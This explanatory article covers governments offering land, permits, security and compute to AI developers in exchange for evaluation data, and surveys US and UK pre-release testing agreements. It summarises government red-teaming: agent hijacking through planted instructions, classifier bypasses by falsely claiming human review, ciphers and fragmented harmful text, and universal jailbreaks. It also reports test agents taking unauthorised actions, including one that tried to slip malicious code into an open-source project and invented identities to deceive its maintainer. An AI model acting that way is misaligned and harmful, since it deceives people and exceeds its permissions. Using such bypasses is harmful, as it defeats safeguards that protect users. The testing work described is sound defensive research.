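# Trading government privileges for AI evaluation data

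## What governments and AI developers would exchange

Trading government privileges for AI evaluation data is a proposed way for governments to find out what advanced AI systems can do and how they fail. A government would grant an AI company things it wants, such as land, building permits, test sites or contracts, on condition that the company hands over information about the safety of its AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, sketches one such deal, in which companies would be open about the AI systems they run internally and would get access to energy and stronger security from the government in return.

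The systems at issue are large general-purpose models, programs trained on huge amounts of text and other data, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The few companies that build the most capable models, known in the field as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Why developers know more than governments

A safety agency can buy a car and crash it to test it, but this approach only partly works for AI models. Anyone can query a released model, but leading companies also have more capable systems in-house, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Outsiders can't easily build a comparable model to study, either. Developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and costs have grown roughly 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to the same review, a rate that would take the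 largest training runs past a billion dollars by 2027. A national government could perhaps afford to build its own model, but it would learn little about other developers' models by doing so.

Some important information is also hard to learn from the finished product, such as what went into the training data, which tests the company ran, and how its staff use the model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes policymakers' access to information about developers' testing and monitoring as limited. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the models that companies use for their own engineering and research. Stix and colleagues expect the information gap to widen for these internal models, because the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released.

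Developers do not know everything either, so a government could get only partial knowledge from them, though still more than it has now. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, warns that standard tests often miss important capabilities and that a test score is hard to translate into a level of risk.

Two government bodies do work that would use such information. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by November 2026 the name on its web page was NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its British counterpart,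 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading systems before their public release and advises policymakers. UK AISI reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and had so far shared its results mainly within government and with the companies.

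### Kinds of evaluation data, from least to most revealing

Evaluation data is information about an AI system's safety: test results, internal safety records, incident reports and access to the model for testing. Access counts as evaluation data because a government that can query a model can produce its own test results.

A developer's own summary, usually a few lines in the public report that accompanies a new model, reveals the least. A government learns that the company looked for a danger and what it concluded, but may learn nothing else. The summary does at least put the company on record. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, examined what Meta had published about weapons-related tests of its Llama 3.1 model. They found a single sentence reporting no meaningful help to malicious actors, and could not tell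 from it whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

A government that receives a developer's test methods along with its results can draw its own conclusions from the numbers. In one of its reports, OpenAI gave its o3 model a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to show how much results can depend on a detail of method.

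Reed and colleagues give another example from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with earlier Gemini models' scores. When they added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Readers of the report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level on these tests.

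Even a full account of methods covers only the questions that the developer chose to ask. Access to query the model lets government testers ask their own, including questions they would rather not show to a company, and check the developer's figures. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form, black-box access, as the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its internal workings. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on how skilfully they choose them. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice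 for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

When the public version of a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester also cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testing a reduced-safeguard model, a version with its refusals and filters weakened or removed, lets the tester find out. Bowen and colleagues showed why knowledge and refusals need separate measurements. To measure knowledge, they gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that probed dangerous knowledge but were mild enough that the models rarely refused. To measure refusals, they rewrote questions from the set as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

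| Model | Correct answers, multiple choice | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 45% | 10–15% |

Judged only by refusals, o1 looks about as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is much better at chemistry, so someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards would get more out of it. Both models date from 2024, and the multiple-choice score is a stand-in that sets only a lower bound on ability. Bowen and colleagues used it because companies usually keep the unrestricted versions private. Government testers have better access, because developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some testers would also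 like to retrain the model on their own data or read its internal activity as it runs. Charnock and colleagues think this can uncover abilities that questioning misses, but it also gives an outsider more chance to work out how the developer built the model.

Internal records and incident reports show what a company already knew and did, which no test of a model can show. For example, they can reveal that two internal tests disagreed or that a safeguard failed in a trial. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure from yes-or-no assurances to full internal reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. At the bottom of that range, OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internal results,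 source code and training data as highly limited, and access in general as being at the developer's discretion.

An incident report is narrower than ordinary information sharing, which goes on continuously and in several directions. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defined an incident report as a formal notice to a designated authority, due within a set time, that a qualifying safety or security incident has occurred. Governments can learn from these reports about failures in real use that even a good test may not have covered.

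The ordering is rough. A government with all of a company's records but no access to its model could not check them, and Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as three separate scales. Still, each kind of data lets a government answer a question that it could not answer with the earlier kinds, and the developer usually gives up more to provide it.

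### What counts as an exchange

A privilege is a benefit that a government can grant to some and withhold from others, such as land, a test site, a contract, a permit, or protection from penalties. In an exchange, a government grants a privilege on condition that a company supplies evaluation data. The quickest way to recognise an exchange is to check that a company that refuses goes without the privilege but is otherwise in the same position as before.

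If reporting is a legal duty, a company that refuses breaks the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require some reports to regulators. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should at least make companies report AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

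A company that gets nothing in return for a promise gives up little by making it and risks little beyond its reputation by breaking it. In 2023 several developers promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing" with governments, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later judged their conduct against this commitment. Companies' own safety policies contain similar language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked one developer down for writing that it "may" engage governments and would "aim to" share information about a dangerous model. CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are close to being promises of this kind, since NIST's announcement of them mentions no privilege.

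In a purchase, the government pays money for the data. Anyone with a budget can offer money, but only the state can grant a privilege, which often appears in no budget. A government contract can involve a purchase or an exchange. If a ministry pays a developer for its test records, it is purchasing them. If the ministry is buying a chatbot for its staff and will consider only bidders that hand over their test records, the chance to win the contract is a privilege, so the arrangement is an exchange.

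A government's proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the company worse off than before. Promising to find the company a site in return for its test results is an offer, while saying its lease will be cancelled unless it provides them is a threat. The distinction depends on what the company already had, or could fairly expect, before the proposal. That is easy to determine for a lease, but much harder for a permit that the company cannot operate without.

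A benefit that developers receive whether or not they share data is not part of an exchange, even if some of them share data out of gratitude or in the hope of later favours. For example, a government might build power lines to every data centre in a region and then ask the AI developers there for their test results. A developer that refuses would still get its electricity.

A government might connect every applicant to the grid within three years, but connect those that supply evaluation data within one. The earlier date is a privilege even though everyone gets a connection, because a company that refuses to supply the data loses two years of operation. It would still be a privilege if every developer accepted the terms, since the benefit would still depend on supplying the data. If the government later sped up connections for all applicants regardless of whether they supply data, which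 it may have good reasons to do, it would have nothing left to offer in this exchange.

### The argument for the exchange

The case for such exchanges comes down to five premises. It needs all of them.

1. **Governments lack data they need.** It is not enough that developers know more. The missing data has to be capable of changing something a government does, such as issuing a warning or preparing for a new kind of attack. Which data that would be is far from settled: Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the kinds of transparency governments should have into private AI development among their open research questions.

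2. **Governments hold privileges that developers want.** A developer has to want the privilege enough to accept the cost and risk of supplying the data, and must be unable to get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere, for instance from a private landowner or another country.

3. **The data supplied would be true and complete.** The company chooses what to hand over, and it is dealing with a government that came to it precisely because it could not see for itself.

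4. **Governments can protect the data and still use it.** A leaked reduced-safeguard model, or a transcript showing how testers got past a filter, could help an attacker, and technical details could help a rival firm. Yet data so closely guarded that no official can act on it is not worth a privilege.

5. **The side effects are smaller than those of the alternatives.** A privilege for one company can put its competitors at a disadvantage, and a relaxed rule can expose people whom the rule protected. The comparison is with the side effects of a legal duty to report, of relying on promises, of paying for the data outright, and of leaving governments to manage with what they can learn on their own.

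## Testing agreements that give governments access to AI models before release

Governments already obtain some evaluation data without granting a specific privilege in return. Since 2024, voluntary agreements have given government testers in the United States and Britain access to leading developers' new models before public release. The case for an exchange depends partly on how much data these agreements yield, since a government has little reason to grant privileges for data that companies will share anyway.

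### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described both as not legally binding. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to research testing methods with the companies and to work with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to them.

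CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to follow the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The deals with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under "updated MOUs", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

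It is hard to tell what the renegotiation changed, because neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the American agreements. In 2024 the institute announced that it wanted to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks" and find ways to reduce those risks. By 2026 the announced aims centred on national security and included giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

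CAISI can examine a model before and after release, often in a version with reduced safeguards, and do related research. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use questions that would be dangerous to reveal. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes, so the results can reach agencies outside the Commerce Department. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the number down by company or stage of development, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations took place before release.

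A June 2026 executive order added a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, with up to 30 days of government access to models that pass its threshold, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. The framework for this was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

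### The British memoranda

UK AISI also depends on the companies' consent. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and intended to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure. Both companies gave it tools and safeguard details that they do not make public.

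The British government, unlike the American one, has published memoranda with developers. They mostly cover economic growth and public services, with a short passage on security. DSIT, the department that houses UK AISI, published the one that is most specific about access, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). In it, Google DeepMind promises to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and to exchange technical information about what AI can do, including signs that progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum does not specify how many days the testers get, which versions of a model they receive, or whether access must come before release.

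In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and the UK government say only that they will continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. In July 2025, OpenAI signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. DBTA's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner to Accelerate AI Innovation* summarises the memorandum's non-binding commitments as exploring the use of OpenAI's models in government and business, possible routes to new infrastructure, and a wider partnership with UK AISI.

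These arrangements look at first like an exchange of testers' access to models for government business. Google DeepMind and its sister company Google Cloud plan to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments, and Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. Anthropic and the British government planned to explore AI tools that help citizens find government services online, as well as opportunities to use British research and data.

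But the memoranda don't make any government privilege depend on supplying evaluation data. Google DeepMind's participation "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" it in any competitive process, and its memorandum, which runs for 36 months, creates no financial commitments and has no legal force. Anthropic's is also non-binding and leaves future procurement decisions open. Under these terms, a developer that kept its models from UK AISI could still bid for the same contracts. A company that has spent a year discussing public services with a department probably learns what that department wants to buy. This is a commercial benefit, but it comes from the wider partnership, and the memoranda don't make it conditional on testing.

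After two years of working with Google DeepMind, UK AISI announced a separate research agreement with the company in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. They plan to share data and ideas and to publish jointly. One of their first topics is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

### What the testers found

The two governments' institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before the company released it in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the three methods they used. They asked the model questions, and in most cases another model graded the answers and a human checked the grades. They gave it tasks to do with software tools in a virtual environment, and it worked on each until it succeeded or reached a step limit. They also had scientists watch it work. Specialists from the National Security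 Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American team with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

For comparison, the testers used two older OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores below are success rates, except in the machine-learning test, where 100% means the largest improvement humans had achieved.

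| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 was largely about as capable as the older models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography. The American hacking result rests on a small number of challenges. A difference of ten percentage points on 40 challenges is only four challenges, and o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had. The British team used a different set of challenges and got the opposite ranking. NIST also cautioned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

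Another problem was that the version of o1 the testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but NIST acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many of the tests. A government that tests an unfinished model may therefore underestimate the finished one. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release, and NIST does not mention any change that OpenAI made as a result. NIST published a summary and a technical report about two weeks after the release. Only the American biology results were made public, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own.

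Tests of safeguards have had clearer effects. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which uses planted instructions to take control of an AI agent, and got past those protections about half of the time. The attack could, in some circumstances, have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

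Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system was built, but CAISI carried out this attack on the version already public. Access before release was useful here mostly as preparation. A government that stopped testing on launch day would probably have missed these flaws.

UK AISI had longer to test OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Testing began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met roughly weekly. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, reduced-safeguard models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off some protections during testing, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get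 past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. After each round of attacks on a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the testers attacked it again.

The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. It also closed gaps that had let harmful material pass without triggering any check. By the end, UK AISI judged the full system substantially stronger. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably be banned before finishing. OpenAI fairly points out that some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find without the special access.

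Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) lists what they found. The testers got text past the classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-review vulnerability, but it restructured its safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers had access to unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores, which let them see how close each attempt came to succeeding.

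Both companies published these accounts on 12 September 2025, and both had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Neither account gives the number of weaknesses left unfixed. Still, both describe specific failures that embarrass the companies, and the fixes are ones a developer would want anyway. The accounts are good evidence that government testers can find problems that a developer's own staff have missed.

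### Why developers take part without payment

The most obvious benefit to companies is free work by skilled attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic both received vulnerability reports that they could act on at once, and both write that long collaborations are more useful than single tests. Better-informed testers find more flaws for the company to fix, which explains why both companies supply prototypes and internal documents. This benefit does less to explain why companies allow tests that only measure what a model can do. OpenAI learned from the o1 test that the model performed about as well as older ones, which is a weak reason to give two governments access to it.

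Developers can also get testing elsewhere. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns in addition to the work with UK AISI, and Anthropic rewards members of the public who report bugs. But developers can't easily get a government's knowledge of threats elsewhere. Anthropic says that governments bring deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. In a separate project, it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, on a classifier for conversations about nuclear misuse. Anthropic then used the classifier on conversations with Claude, according to its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

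Even this benefit may not depend on membership, because Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build similar safeguards. A company could then benefit from the government's knowledge without giving any government access to its own models.

A single point of contact is a smaller benefit to developers than it sounds. CAISI's official role is to be industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, which could spare a developer from dealing with many agencies. But NIST does not reserve this role for companies with agreements. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still had to negotiate the release of their newest models in mid-2026 with many agencies, which sometimes disagreed with each other.

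Reputation probably matters more, especially with customers who worry about security. When Microsoft signed in May 2026, its executive Natasha Crampton called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Government testing lets a company point to scrutiny by someone it does not pay. The first companies to join benefit most. Once all the main competitors have signed, staying out may hurt a company's reputation more than joining helps it.

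Developers also have a political reason to help a national testing body succeed, which is that they prefer it to state testing. The 2024 agreements came during a push for regulation that included a controversial California bill, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", as quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's head of global affairs was more explicit in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), arguing that states should not conduct highly technical reviews and that Congress should strengthen CAISI to lead the work. Lehane also supports state laws that require incident reports and independent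 audits, so this position isn't simply a wish to avoid rules.

The timing of the agreements suggests that the technical benefits are only part of the explanation. The government had offered free testing and expertise since 2024, but CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models, including clearance before release, according to Axios. The companies must have been negotiating before those reports appeared, so the reports did not cause the agreements, but the same change in political mood may have contributed. Google DeepMind had already been working with UK AISI for about two years, so it was not opposed to government testing in general.

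Free testing, reputation and political advantage together seem enough to explain why developers allow limited access. They may not be enough to persuade a company to accept much heavier demands, such as a longer delay before release or the disclosure of internal records about its failures. If a government offers privileges in exchange for evaluation data, it would do better to ask for these concessions than for the access it already has.

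### Limits of the agreements

The first constraint is time. The institutes tested o1 for a "limited period" and did not publish the number of days. They described their findings as preliminary and thought that more time and resources could have changed the conclusions. UK AISI spent months working on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which was much more productive, partly because the work was not tied to the launch of one product. A developer racing a competitor to market has little reason to allow months for every model, even if it finds the testers useful.

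The agreements' published terms do not oblige developers to act on findings, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". OpenAI and Anthropic made many improvements, but these mostly addressed flaws that could be fixed with much less disruption than cancelling a launch. The published tests do not show what would happen if evaluators found a serious danger that a developer could remove only by delaying a model for months.

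Developers can withhold access too. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Mythos is a version of Anthropic's strongest model offered to vetted users, with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology research. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The decision worried people in the British government, but neither side said the relationship had ended, and a later test remained possible.

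A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had published unfavourable results about the previous version, Mythos 5. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 hacking test runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe ordinary use.

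Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened containment. It may have had a practical reason to keep the next version from UK AISI for a time, or the American restrictions on who could use the model may have mattered more, but the reason isn't public. Either way, the British testers lost their chance to influence the safeguards before launch, and they couldn't insist on access because the agreement wasn't legally binding.

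Testers' resources are another limit, particularly in the United States. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million in mid-2026 and needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of the AI Action Plan, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Axios cited. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's yearly allocation lower, at $10 million, or about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The two American figures may count different things. At that ratio, the British budget would be around $80 million, close to the estimate of what CAISI needs.

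CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director. The White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials closer to the president's AI advisers because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Others feared officials might soften or suppress its findings to please the industry.

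The public would find it hard to notice if they did. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. NIST does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June, but anyone can download that model, so CAISI needed no agreement to test it.

These weaknesses also affect trades of government privileges for evaluation data. A government can get more data by granting land or permits, without adding much to its testing budget, but it still needs people who can run the tests and read the records. With its current staff and funding, CAISI might gain more from a larger budget than from better access.

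## Compute, land and government contracts as payment

A government that wants more than the testing agreements provide, such as months of testing or internal records, has to offer developers something they can't easily get elsewhere. This is difficult because the companies whose data it most wants, those with the most capable models, are also among the biggest buyers of land, power and computer chips. They may place little value on these resources even when they are expensive for the government to provide.

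### Federal land under Executive Order 14141

The US government once wrote a trade of this kind into policy. On 14 January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centres, meaning ones that could produce a model roughly matching or beating the best of its time. Companies would compete for the sites, and the winners could apply for leases and federal permits. The aim was to have the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

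Section 4(h) of the order set out ten terms for the leases. The fifth required a company that owned or operated one of these data centres to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The memorandum would provide for "collaborative research and evaluations" to assess national-security and other significant risks. It would cover every model the company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a company could not have avoided the term by training a model elsewhere and only running it on federal land. The seventh term added regular assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites.

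This was a true exchange, because a company that refused the terms would have lost only the lease. It is unclear how much data it would have produced, because the order didn't specify how long the testers would have, which versions of a model they would get, or whether they would see internal records. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had memoranda with the institute, the fifth term would mainly have made it harder to withdraw. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI might also have joined a year earlier than they did if they had wanted a site.

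A developer could also have kept its most sensitive model off federal land. The order let one company own a data centre and another operate it, so a cloud company might have signed the memorandum and then rented its machines to a developer that had signed nothing. The cloud company could not have given testers access to the developer's model. The two departments also had discretion over the terms, because they were to require them only "as appropriate".

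Winning bidders would have had to pay fair market value for the land, as well as the costs of environmental reviews and of eventually dismantling the buildings. They would also have had to secure enough new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour. The main benefit to them would have been a site near transmission lines and a quicker route to permits. The clean-power requirement would probably have cost much more to meet than the evaluation requirements, so a lack of bids would have been weak evidence that developers objected to testing.

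### The revocation and later site offers

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about six months after Biden signed it, with a single sentence in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House criticized the old order's "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements", which have nothing to do with model evaluations. The administration also kept CAISI's testing agreements and later added to them, so the evaluation terms probably disappeared because they were in the same order as requirements the White House disliked.

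The new order offers companies more support with fewer requirements. The old order required tenants to bear the costs, but the new one directs the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify on size alone, for instance if its sponsor has committed $500 million or if it will add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Companies don't have to supply evaluation data to get the financial support or the federal land.

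A day later the Department of Energy (DOE) chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025) summarises the four invitations to bid, which the department issued in September and October. Bidders would compete on technological readiness, finances and their plans for obtaining permits. The summary doesn't mention any terms on model evaluations.

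The winning bidders must still negotiate their leases, so the department could add an evaluation term then. The term would also be more durable in a lease than in an executive order, because a signed lease normally still binds the company after a change of president, and the department expects the data centres to operate for ten years or more. The terms in Executive Order 14141 were never written into leases, at least on the Energy Department's land. When Trump revoked them, the department had only asked industry for comments on 16 possible sites.

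### Electricity, permits and security

Land isn't very scarce, since developers can put a training cluster almost anywhere with enough power. Perkins Coie considers grid connections and transmission access the biggest potential weak points for large new power projects on the federal sites. A government can therefore offer developers more with faster access to electricity than with land.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made a similar proposal in its 2025 response to a White House request for ideas. It wants the government to set up "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Federal agencies would speed up environmental permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. They would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move chosen orders to the front of the queue, to get gas turbines and transformers to the zones.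 Few private sellers can offer that kind of priority, but it makes other buyers wait longer for their equipment.

In return, companies would have to protect their models well enough to resist state-backed hackers. IFP does not ask for evaluation data in this trade. It wants the AI Safety Institute to use technical information from developers, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to understand unreleased models, but it does not make the zones conditional on supplying that information.

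IFP's reasoning about security could still extend to evaluations. IFP argues that a developer that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't risks falling behind them, and that help with power and permits would make the spending commercially sensible. A developer that gives testers three months with a new model also risks falling behind, and an earlier grid connection could make up for the delay. But a developer would probably want a larger privilege for evaluation data than for security, because good security protects its own property, while an evaluation may produce embarrassing results, as UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 did.

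The federal government has had less to offer in such a trade since July 2025, when Executive Order 14318 set out to speed up permits for all qualifying projects, whether or not the companies behind them share data. The more the order succeeds, the less the government can get in return for faster permits, one of its most useful privileges. Perkins Coie called the extent of this fast-tracking "a critical unanswered question", so the government may still be able to offer to shorten some delays.

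Stix and colleagues sketch a deal in which the government would offer security help as well as energy. In return, a company would write up a new system's capabilities, test results and safeguards before its own staff start using it, and share this with relevant government agencies.

The security help could be worth a lot to a developer, which can hire security consultants but not an intelligence agency. IFP wrote in early 2025 that no AI training data centre had reached Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for withstanding routine attacks by the most capable state hackers.

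A government can't easily refuse to help secure the models of a developer that keeps its internal records private, because a foreign state may then steal them, which is a loss for the government as well. Developers know this, so they may expect protection anyway. A government could give everyone a basic level of protection and reserve extras, such as simulated attacks or help with vetting staff, for companies that share data. But it could withhold only the extras it can tolerate developers going without, and those are likely to be the less valuable ones.

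### Public computing power

The leading developers have far more computing power, or compute, than governments do, so it is a less obvious payment than developers' great need for it suggests. Executive Order 14141 even treated tenants on federal land as a source of compute, requiring them to draw up plans for making spare capacity available to startups and small firms.

The main American public programme is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a government-industry partnership that allocates compute to research projects. By comparison, the largest private data centres under construction in early 2025 had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips each, according to IFP, and they have grown since. CAISI's whole annual budget would pay for about 1% of a billion-dollar training run. A leading developer is unlikely to open its records for a contribution of that size.

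Public compute could still attract startups, academics and independent researchers. IFP notes that just hosting a model for others to use can be too expensive for them, and proposes that NAIRR host American open-source models free of charge. A government could require evaluation data in return for free hosting, and applicants would be unlikely to find a better offer.

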